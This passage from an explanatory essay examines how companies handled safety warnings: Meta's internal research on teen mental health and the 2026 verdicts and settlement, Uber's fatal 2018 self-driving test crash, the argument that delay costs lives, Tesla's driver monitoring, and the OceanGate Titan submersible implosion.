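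Some staff disagreed. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another feared that keeping quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies, which knew cigarettes were harmful and kept that to themselves. Horwitz first reported that staff had privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. A different version of the story, reprinted in The Tech Oversight Project's *Bombshell Emails Expose Meta's Laissez Faire Sex Trafficking Policy, Lies to Congress* (2025), attributes this to one staffer, does not specify whom the staffer told, and refers only to Facebook, whereas the first version included Instagram.

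Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the company had stopped the study because the study's method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations. The underlying documents were not public at the time.

The pilot's ability to show cause and effect depends mainly on whether people chose to leave Facebook or were randomly assigned to leave. People who choose to quit differ from those who stay, and may already be starting to feel better for other reasons. Random assignment removes this problem because the two groups should then be alike on average in every other respect, so the difference between their average scores estimates the effect of leaving. Comparing the same people before and after their week off would be much weaker evidence, particularly in 2020, when the pandemic could change anyone's mood within a week. Horwitz does not report how participants were assigned or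 how many there were.

Even in a randomized study, participants would know whether they had given up Facebook, and those who had read that it is bad for them might expect to feel better and answer accordingly. This is the reasonable version of Meta's complaint about the media narrative. But almost every experiment of this type has the same weakness. A flawed pilot is normally a reason to run a better study, and researchers can reduce this bias by adding outcomes that depend less on people's opinions, such as sleep records.

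At best, the pilot showed that a week without Facebook made its participants feel somewhat better, but it could not measure how years of using Instagram affect a 14-year-old.

### What outside researchers have found

A much larger experiment took place in the same year, with Meta's cooperation. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied about 35,000 adults before the 2020 US election. They randomly assigned some to leave one of the platforms for six weeks and others for one week. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04, and an exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for most of it.

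These results point in the same direction as Mercury's, but they also show that effects this small are hard to measure. For a study with n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about √(2/n) standard deviations. With 500 people in each group, that is 0.063, as large as the effect. An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 at the usual significance threshold would require roughly 4,400 people per group. A small pilot that finds a clear result has probably exaggerated the effect.

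*Social Media and Mental Health*, by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022), compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in its early years. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived on their campus, compared with that of students at colleges that did not yet have it. This is good evidence that Facebook caused the decline, but it covers college students and a version of Facebook from two decades ago.

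The evidence on teenagers is mostly correlational. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed it in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) and did not conclude that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population, although it recognized that some young people come to harm. The same year, the US Surgeon General advised that there was not yet enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children. The two positions are compatible because a lack of proof of harm does not establish safety.

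An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. If 3 percent of users became worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.03 standard deviations, which most studies would miss.

Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that he still believed science had not proved that social media harms mental health. This is defensible as a claim about teenagers in general, but less persuasive as a reason to dismiss a warning about particular filters and vulnerable girls. Meta had itself ended a study that might have helped to settle whether social media harms mental health more generally.

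### Research after the 2021 leaks

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had taken from the company. Some of the research concerned Instagram's effect on teenage girls' body image. That month Zuckerberg emailed senior colleagues to ask whether the company should change its approach to research on social issues. He wrote that Apple seemed to do less of this research and attract less criticism.

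He was right about the incentive, because a company that studies the harm its products do creates evidence for journalists and plaintiffs, while one that does no such research can truthfully say it has seen no data. The email raised the question but contained no order to stop the research, and Meta continued to study its users.

Getting the company to act on the findings was harder. Massachusetts alleges that Clegg asked Zuckerberg in August 2021 for more staff to work on compulsive use, bullying and self-harm, warning that the existing effort was "understaffed and fragmented". Clegg asked again in November and later scaled the request down, but Susan Li, a senior finance executive, replied that staffing was too constrained. Emily Dalton Smith, a product vice president, told colleagues that the company had made a lot of progress on research but not on getting it into products.

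A 2021 survey asked users aged 13 to 15 about a single week on Instagram. According to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*, 27 percent said they had witnessed bullying, 21 percent had experienced negative social comparison, 13 percent had received unwanted sexual advances and 8.4 percent had seen content about self-harm. The figures do not measure how much these experiences hurt them. At the federal trial in Oakland, both sides quoted another survey to the jury. The states emphasized that one in five teenagers felt worse after using the apps, while Meta emphasized that 41 percent felt positively.

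Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram on well-being, testified in several of the trials. Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* that, according to Béjar, the company had kept the key findings of one large study from its employees and never disclosed them to parents.

Company lawyers edited slides that Instagram's well-being team was preparing for Mosseri, according to a staff chat from July 7, 2023, which the states showed in Oakland (MLex, 2026). The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the rate of adults, and content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to one that they "care deeply" about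 it.

Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, wrote that the edits could change the outcome of the discussion. His colleague Meagan Palatino guessed that the lawyers did not want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. She also copied an instruction from an in-house lawyer that slides for the most senior people should create "no litigation exposure risk".

If Palatino guessed correctly, Bandura's "arrangements of non-responsibility" describe this well. The executives would not have to ignore a warning, because they would never receive it in full. Mosseri testified that the chat was "all news to me", that he had never encouraged anyone to bring him less information, and that lawyers reviewed such material so that he had the best information possible. Fogu said the team had put anything removed from the beginning of the presentation back in later, and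 that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections Instagram launched in 2024, which would mean the executives did receive the warning in some form.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Meta had improperly withheld parts of the chat from the states by claiming they were legal advice, when the lawyers had been giving business advice. She ruled on what Meta had to hand over in the lawsuit, not on whether the lawyers had been wrong to edit the slides.

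### The verdicts and the settlement

On March 25, 2026, the Los Angeles jury found against both Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) records that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and failed to warn adequately of the danger, and that each failure was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. The jurors also found that Meta knew or reasonably should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, which does not establish that Meta actually knew. The form's questions covered Instagram as a whole, so the jury made no separate finding about filters.

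The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay $4.2 million of the total and Google $1.8 million. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the jurors evidently thought Meta had been worse than careless. Meta's lawyers had argued that her troubled home life explained her difficulties and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

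A New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta the day before, in a case mainly about sexual predators. It found that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were, in violation of the state's Unfair Practices Act, and ordered the company to pay $375 million. Newsday reported that the jury also found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. In August, after a second phase of the case, the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to delete personal information it had collected from users under 13 (WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*). Meta said after the March verdict that it would appeal. No higher court appears to have ruled on the Los Angeles or New Mexico verdict by early December 2026.

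Two more trials ended without a verdict. A Tennessee jury began hearing that state's case in July, and the Oakland trial opened on August 18 with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey representing 29 states. On August 26 Meta settled with 47 states, including Tennessee, as well as the District of Columbia and three territories. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), Meta maintained that its actions had been "reasonable and lawful at all times". Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, so she never ruled on whether the states' allegations were true.

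Meta will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. Connecticut's attorney general told reporters that about $600 million of the total was for the earlier Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal (MLex, 2026). Even at the maximum, the average yearly payment would be less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

The changes to the products may matter more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones for users under 18:

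- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications overnight or during school hours, by default
- no display of like counts
- no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures
- the option of a feed that Meta does not personalize

Meta must also do more to detect users' ages and must accept an independent auditor, who may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Meta has six months to change the products (PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026)). For minors, the deal brings back the filter ban that Stewart proposed in 2019 and goes further than the Daisy default that Meta's researchers recommended in 2020.

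The final $5 billion or so depends on Meta's competitors. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported that YouTube and TikTok would have to adopt similar protections and pay a matching sum between them. If they adopt the protections, Instagram's daily limit will fall to one hour. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, argued that teenagers move between dozens of apps and that only an industry-wide solution would work. He has a point, because a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. But in 2023 Meta used a similar argument to defend leaving filters available, noting that every major platform had them.

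The settlement does not cover the thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts, which were continuing when EPIC published *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

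## Self-driving cars: Uber's fatal crash and the argument that delay costs lives

On March 13, 2018, executives at the ride-hailing company Uber received a warning about their self-driving test cars. Five days later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian. The warning contained measurements, whereas Zuckerberg could say that nobody had measured the harm from beauty filters. But companies that build self-driving cars also have an unusually good reason to hurry, because cars that drive more safely than people could save thousands of lives a year.

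### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Uber paid the woman behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

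The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for 20 months. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing so.

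The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had set it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber allowed that only when it would prevent a collision, not when it would only make one less severe. The car sounded an alarm and prepared to slow down gently.

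A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. By this rough calculation, stopping from 43 mph at Uber's limit for automated braking, 0.71 g, takes about 88 feet, and Herzberg was only about 74 feet away. But police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which shortens the distance to about 68 feet. Full braking at that moment might just have stopped the car in time, but allowing for the brakes' response time, it would more likely have hit her at a much lower speed.

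### Miller's email

Robbie Miller, a testing operations manager, sent his 890-word warning to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president of software. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) made it public nine months later. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. He added that operators who repeatedly made mistakes often kept their jobs.

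He said cars had suffered damage nearly every other day in February. Smart Cities Dive quotes his complaint that they were "hitting things every 15,000 miles" and reports that operators had to take control every one to three miles. Uber boasted in late 2017 of driving 84,000 miles a week. At that rate, one collision every 15,000 miles would mean five or six a week, which roughly agrees with his report of damage nearly every other day.

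Uber's own records look much less alarming. They list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle ran into Uber's. The two accounts may be compatible, because Miller blamed operators as well as software and probably counted damage done while people were driving. His figures therefore don't show that the software was hitting something every other day.

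Miller asked Uber to put a second operator back in each car and sharply cut the fleet, according to WIRED's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). He also urged the unit to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety" (Fortune, 2018).

Miller had complained before. When he reported an incident in November 2017, someone told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time", according to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018). The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash* cites a Daily Mail report that none of the executives answered his March email and that he left three days after sending it. Gizmodo says he was going to another job, so he may have felt freer than his colleagues to be blunt.

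Business Insider reported that a lead safety driver emailed Meyhofer a list of grievances a couple of days before the crash, including the loss of the second operator. The story relied largely on unnamed employees and was published before Miller's email became public, so this could be a separate warning or a confused account of his. An operator named Kelley, whom Uber had fired in January, told Business Insider that he lost his job for raising safety concerns. Uber said he had let a car roll through a stop sign and later admitted it. He disputed this when he spoke to CityLab (2018).

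### One operator and weaker brakes

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to note what the software got wrong. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new dashboard tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both, and that the change let it run more cars. Some staff heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but Uber told WIRED that cost was not a factor.

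The tablet was a reasonable response to concerns about workload, but it did nothing about boredom. People watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, an effect known as automation complacency. Google discovered this in 2013, when employees who were supposed to supervise its self-driving cars typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to build cars that needed no supervisor. At Uber, Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told WIRED that he and his colleagues were "very uneasy" about sending them out alone.

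Uber could have checked on lone operators using the camera that faced the driver's seat in every car. Supervisors seldom looked at the footage, but when they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 people breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage. Uber's cars had driven her route about 50,000 times, and each uneventful trip made the arrangement seem safer, much as the shuttle's safe returns had done in Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance.

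Uber's engineers said they restricted the brakes for safety. In a November 2017 email that Business Insider saw, several of them argued that sudden manoeuvres "have real-world risk" if the operator doesn't take over in time and other drivers aren't paying attention. Uber later gave a similar reason, saying it wanted to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. The worry had a basis, since another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 incidents in Uber's records, and such collisions are more likely when a car brakes hard for a shadow.

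Employees also suggested a less respectable motive. Leaders wanted to impress the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a smooth ride in a planned demonstration, and two days before the engineers' email, a product manager had set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. The timing suggests that comfort was the reason, but doesn't prove it. The larger problem is that the engineers' argument depended on an alert operator, and Uber had just removed the person most likely to notice when the operator wasn't paying attention.

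Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved these problems within nine months of the crash, partly by changing the frequency of Uber's radars. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research group's track test the Volvo also stopped in time or slowed sharply.

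### How much the warning would have changed

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. The NTSB also blamed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

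Miller's email does not appear in any of the NTSB's 19 findings, but of his requests, the one for a second operator most closely addressed what went wrong. A colleague in the next seat would probably have objected to the television show and might have seen Herzberg. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photos at work told WIRED that they would never have done it with someone beside them. A smaller fleet would have reduced the chance of a fatal crash on any given night, though nobody can say whether Vasquez's car would have been withdrawn.

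Other parts of the warning had little to do with Herzberg's death. Miller complained about badly trained operators, but the NTSB ruled out Vasquez's experience and knowledge of the system as factors. Vasquez had completed the training and received a bonus for her performance. As reported in the press, Miller wrote about operators' conduct and the handling of incidents, but not about the braking restrictions.

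Five days was also a short time to check a departing manager's figures and reorganize a fleet, but it was long enough to pause testing, since Uber grounded every test car the day after the crash. Barentine's team had been uneasy about lone operators for about five months by then, so Uber had more time to reconsider using them than the date of Miller's email suggests.

Uber returned to public roads in December 2018 with two operators per car, a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also introduced "concern reporting", which let any employee ask for testing to stop. Someone else could refuse the request, so this fell short of stop authority, the recognized power of a named person or body to halt a test. The changes show that Uber could alter its decisions in response to evidence, though it took a death, so its earlier reasons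 don't meet the definition of a rationalization. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### The case for hurrying

The NTSB itself told the US Senate that automated driving could greatly reduce road deaths. Crashes killed 36,560 people in the United States in 2018, and human error played a part in most of them. If a company has a safer automated driver and keeps it off the road for a year, people die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody holds a hearing about them, because nobody can tell which victims the technology would have saved. A manager who considers only the crashes her product might cause therefore overlooks the moral importance of the deaths it could prevent.

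Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made this argument in 2016 to defend Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to watch the road. In Tesla's *Master Plan, Part Deux*, he wrote that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already much safer than a person driving without it. He argued that it would be "morally reprehensible" to hold it back merely to avoid bad publicity or lawsuits.

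In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how many lives could be saved by introducing automated cars earlier. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They projected deaths in many scenarios, varying how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. In the short term, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more lives in every scenario, sometimes over half a million more.

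The model's core formula for the number of lives saved in a year is D × s × (1 − r), where D is the number of people who would die that year with only human drivers, s is the share of all miles that automated cars cover, and r is their death rate divided by the human rate. With the 2018 death toll, cars that are 10 percent safer and cover a tenth of all miles would save about 366 people a year, and cars that are 75 percent safer and cover half the miles would save about 13,700.

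Most of the benefit therefore comes from the later, better cars. Five years of the early cars would save about 1,800 people, and almost 70,000 more if using them brought the later cars forward by five years. The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve because people use them. If engineers could learn as much from simulations and closed tracks, waiting would lead to far fewer extra deaths.

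The argument against delay depends on self-driving cars being safer than human drivers from the start. If they were 10 percent more dangerous, the formula that gives 366 fewer deaths a year for safer cars would give 366 extra deaths. Even a car that is safer than the average driver could make the roads more dangerous if its first buyers were sober, experienced people who already drove better than average.

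By 2026 there was good evidence that automated cars could drive more safely than people. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports on the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that figure is even roughly right, keeping such cars off suitable roads leads to more injuries.

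Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how it defined a comparable driver, because its cars work only in certain cities and people don't report every minor crash. The analysis is also less informative about deaths. A little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over the distance studied, too few for a precise comparison.

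### Why the argument did not cover Uber's test fleet

Kalra and Groves modelled self-driving cars that were safer than the human drivers they replaced. Uber's cars in 2018 were not safer than human drivers and did not replace them. If Miller was right, a human had to take over every few miles. Uber had also stopped carrying passengers in its self-driving cars in November 2017, so testing a Volvo in Tempe at night did not take any drunk or tired drivers off the road. The test drives put other people at risk, and their only possible benefit was what Uber's engineers learned from them.

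Uber may not have learned much from the extra loops. A former analyst who reviewed problems from the road told WIRED he was baffled by how many loops the company drove. Uber later conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". The fleet also could not have proved its safety by distance alone. At 84,000 miles a week, it would have needed about 23 years to cover 100 million miles, the distance over which human drivers cause roughly one death.

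Miller was also not asking Uber to abandon self-driving cars, so the fair comparison is between testing with one operator and testing more slowly with two. A second operator would have raised costs or reduced mileage, which was a serious objection in a unit that feared closure. But Waymo and others were developing the same technology, so slowing Uber's testing would have delayed the technology far less than it delayed Uber.

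The crash itself caused a much longer delay. Uber kept its cars off public roads for nine months, and in late 2019 it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. On the night of the crash, Vasquez told a police officer that it would be "a setback for the whole industry". A company that believes its technology will save lives has an additional reason to prevent deaths during testing, because they can delay that technology.

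### Tesla's dispute over watching the driver

Tesla's cars did replace ordinary driving, so Musk's argument fits them better than Uber's. But his claim applied only to Autopilot "when used correctly", and the system checked whether drivers were paying attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, so a driver could still rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2018 that Tesla engineers had discussed adding a camera to track drivers' eyes, or more sensors in the steering wheel. Its unnamed sources said Musk and other executives rejected the ideas because of the cost and fears that the devices would not work well or would annoy drivers with too many alerts. Musk replied on Twitter that the company had turned down eye tracking "for being ineffective, not for cost". The engineers' proposals and any test results are not public, so outsiders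 can't tell how explicitly the engineers warned of deaths or who is right about why Tesla rejected their ideas.

If eye tracking didn't work, that would be a valid answer to the engineers, and a better one than pointing to the lives Autopilot might save. But General Motors had been selling a driver-assistance system with an attention camera since 2017, and Uber put gaze-monitoring cameras in its test cars within months of Musk's reply. This doesn't prove that the cameras prevent crashes, but it suggests that other engineers thought them worth having.

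Tesla had also heard the concern from outside the company. After a Tesla driver died in Florida in 2016 while using Autopilot, the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. In February 2020 the NTSB's chairman said Tesla was the only one of the six that had not formally responded.

Tesla began using a cabin camera to monitor Autopilot drivers in 2021. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings, after federal regulators concluded that its checks on drivers' attention were inadequate. Tesla did not accept that conclusion. The argument that delay costs lives had never justified refusing better monitoring, because Tesla could have added a camera without taking Autopilot away from anyone, and a camera that kept more drivers watching the road would have met Musk's condition more often.

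## The Titan submersible: safety rules described as an obstacle to innovation

On June 18, 2023, the submersible Titan imploded at a depth of 3,346 metres on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. The pilot was Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, the American company that built and operated the vessel. Unlike Uber's executives, whose test cars endangered operators and pedestrians rather than themselves, Rush rode in his own product and evidently believed in it. He also received more warnings than they did, over more than five years, and had an answer to most of them.

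### A hull that no outsider had approved

At the Titanic's depth of 3,800 metres, water presses on each square centimetre of a hull with the weight of nearly 400 kilograms. Engineers usually build hulls for such depths as steel or titanium spheres, because a sphere spreads the load evenly. OceanGate wanted a craft that could hold five people and didn't need a dedicated mother ship, so it used a carbon-fibre cylinder about five inches thick, with titanium ends glued on. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, the company never confirmed that the finished cylinder matched the values its designers had assumed, and did not know how many dives it would last.

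Passengers can't see a flaw inside a five-inch wall, and a hull that fails deep underwater gives them no time to escape. An owner can reassure them by having a submersible "classed", meaning that an independent society checks its design, construction and condition against published standards. One such society, the American Bureau of Shipping, has classed around 100 submersibles since the 1960s, according to its *Pressure Hull Requirements for Passenger Submersibles*. OceanGate had its first submersible classed, but it never had Titan classed or registered it with any country.

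### Lochridge's inspection

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot, inspected Titan in January 2018 as the engineers prepared to hand it over to his team. He listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. On the inspection form, he noted that the engineering director had refused to give him the viewport's pressure-test results. The viewport's maker had rated it to only about 650 metres, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). Lochridge wrote that managers had dismissed his earlier concerns and that Titan "should not be manned during any of the upcoming trials", as WMEX reported.

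Lochridge later told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 2018) that his cover letter had gone to the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the directors of engineering, operations and human resources. The day after Lochridge submitted the report, Rush and three colleagues met him for two hours, and Rush recorded the conversation. Lochridge asked for more tests of the hull. BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower* quotes Rush's reply that he understood the risk and was "going into it with eyes open". Rush acknowledged that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his attention to safety, but said Lochridge's view was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take".

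OceanGate fired him on January 23, explaining in a letter that he and Rush were at an impasse over the hull. The Coast Guard found that the company took no action on the report.

### Why the complaint went nowhere

On February 6, Lochridge complained to OSHA that OceanGate had retaliated against him. The law he complained under let OSHA investigate the firing but not the submersible. OSHA later said, in a statement carried by The Pulse of NH's *OceanGate whistleblower says he had 'no confidence' in development of Titan sub*, that only the Coast Guard had jurisdiction over the design and construction of vessels. His concerns about the submersible, the part of the complaint that mattered most to future passengers, therefore had to pass from OSHA to the Coast Guard.

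An OSHA investigator emailed it on February 26 to a Coast Guard representative who had previously handled such cases. Forensic examiners later concluded that the email never arrived, although the representative received other OSHA messages sent before and after that date. In August 2019 OSHA sent the Coast Guard spreadsheets of cases, including one that listed OceanGate's case as settled, but nobody acted on it. Lochridge himself had not contacted the Coast Guard about the hull.

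The retaliation case stalled too. The investigator had a large backlog, and the Coast Guard concluded that OSHA received evidence from both sides but never began investigating. OSHA maintains that it opened an investigation, interviewed Lochridge and kept to the normal timeline. In March, according to the BBC, OceanGate asked him to drop the complaint and pay $10,000 towards legal costs. In June it sued him for giving OSHA confidential information. In 2015 Washington State's supreme court had struck down a law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, and the state did not restore such protection until 2021. The two sides settled in November 2018, as ABC13 reported, and Lochridge withdrew his complaint the next month. He said he and his wife had just wanted the ordeal to be over.

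The Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity that might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic dives. That is plausible, because Titan's two hulls made 26 dives in Washington waters, where the Coast Guard had authority. But the Coast Guard admits that its inspectors lacked expertise in submersibles, and Rush intended to avoid those inspectors. In 2017, a Coast Guard reservist who worked for OceanGate warned him that taking paying passengers to the Titanic would be illegal. The reservist testified that Rush planned to register Titan in the Bahamas and dive in international waters, and that Rush said he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard ever confronted him.

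### The first hull cracks

In March 2018 more than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter telling Rush that his "experimental" approach could have results ranging "from minor to catastrophic". The Coast Guard's exhibits attribute the letter to the Marine Technology Society (2018), whose rules prevented it from sending the letter formally. The warning came from outside the company, but Rush received a draft and phoned the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain.

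That December, Rush took the first hull to 3,939 metres alone. In April 2019 he took three people to 3,760 metres. One of them, who owned and piloted a submersible, heard noises like gunshots and emailed Rush that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down. He asked how many more dives Rush planned and what his "go/no-go criteria" were. Rush said he might make as many as five more, to gather data, but named no criteria.

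OceanGate's engineering director testified that he also told Rush that spring that the hull was flexing too much, and refused to approve the summer's Titanic dives. Rush scheduled more test dives in response. On May 29 a pilot shone a light behind the hull's lining and found a crack, which turned out to be about four feet long. According to a former director, Rush wanted to grind it out, repair the hull and dive again within three weeks. OceanGate told customers that it had postponed the expedition because the support ship had withdrawn, and did not mention the crack. In July it fired the engineering director.

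In October OceanGate tested the cracked hull in a pressure chamber and, based on the results, limited it to 3,000 metres, too shallow to reach the Titanic. The results changed Rush's plans, but he remained committed to carbon fibre. When an engineering director suggested building one of the next two hulls entirely from titanium, the chief operating officer replied that Rush would consider only carbon fibre for the cylinder.

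### The alarm and the bang

Rush's main technical answer to the warnings was a monitoring system. Acoustic sensors monitored the hull for sounds of damage, and strain gauges measured how far it deformed. The pilot's display turned yellow after 30 to 50 loud events and red above 50. Rush had some expert support, as a consulting engineer wrote in June 2018 that the system should detect an impending failure early enough to prevent a catastrophe. OceanGate also used the system as a substitute for analysis. When Collier Aerospace, which calculated stresses for the second hull, asked about fatigue from repeated dives, OceanGate replied that the sensors would detect damage as it grew.

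Nobody had shown that the alarm would sound in time. OceanGate never tested a full-size hull to destruction, so it did not know what sounds would come before a collapse, or how long before. Rush set the alarm thresholds himself, and no employee could explain them to the Coast Guard. A Boeing engineer testified that a hull could buckle without setting off the alarm. An engineer from a University of Washington laboratory that had worked with OceanGate thought the system was useful only between dives, for deciding whether the hull was still fit.

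On July 15, 2022, as Titan's second hull neared the surface at the end of dive 80 (a count that included the first hull's dives), the people inside heard a loud bang, and so did a crew in a small boat above. Rush said that Titan had probably shifted in its frame. A contractor who doubted this took her concerns to the director of administration. She testified that the director told her she lacked an "explorer mindset", which the director disputes. The contractor went home early. The engineering director, a software engineer whom OceanGate had promoted that winter, noticed that some strain readings had shifted and told Rush, but nobody removed the lining to look at the hull.

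In a sound hull, strain is roughly proportional to depth, so a graph of strain against depth is close to a straight line. Up to dive 80, Titan's graphs were straight. On dives 81, 82 and 83, the lines bent at shallow depths, shallower than about 500 metres at some gauges, because the hull had become less stiff. OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which produces a curve that follows the submersible's descent and ascent and hides the bend. The change was obvious when investigators plotted the same data against depth.

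Investigators also found that layers of carbon fibre in the wreckage had separated, with dust between them where they had rubbed together. They concluded that layers had separated on dive 80. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) blamed an inadequate engineering process and a flawed analysis of the monitoring data. The agency also found further damage after dive 82, according to Newser's *Engineering Was Flawed for Titan, NTSB Decides* (2025).

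OceanGate then left Titan outdoors in Newfoundland for about six months, through freezing and thawing. Its engineering director wanted to bring the craft home and inspect the inside of the hull, but was told that shipping cost too much. Dive 88 was the first deep dive of 2023. The computer holding that year's readings was too badly damaged for investigators to recover them, so nobody knows what Rush saw on the display. The Canadian board concluded that the acoustic alarm did not work as intended.

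The bends in the graphs are easier to see in hindsight than they were for people who had never plotted them. But the loud bang needed an explanation even if no one could read the graphs, and OceanGate could have checked Rush's explanation by removing the lining. The Coast Guard found that the company had never aborted a dive because of the monitoring system, and that three of the system's eight acoustic sensors had probably stopped working by 2022. Rush had promised that the system would give warning, and it did so 11 months before the implosion. His reliance on it comes closer to a rationalization than anything known about Uber or Meta, although he may have failed to understand the readings rather than chosen to ignore them.

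### "Outside of an already accepted system"

In its February 2019 post *Why Isn't Titan Classed?*, OceanGate argued that classification societies "often have a multi-year approval cycle" for new designs because no standards exist for them (quoted in the *Washington Examiner*). It also made the broader claim that innovation is by definition "outside of an already accepted system" (quoted in *Outside*).

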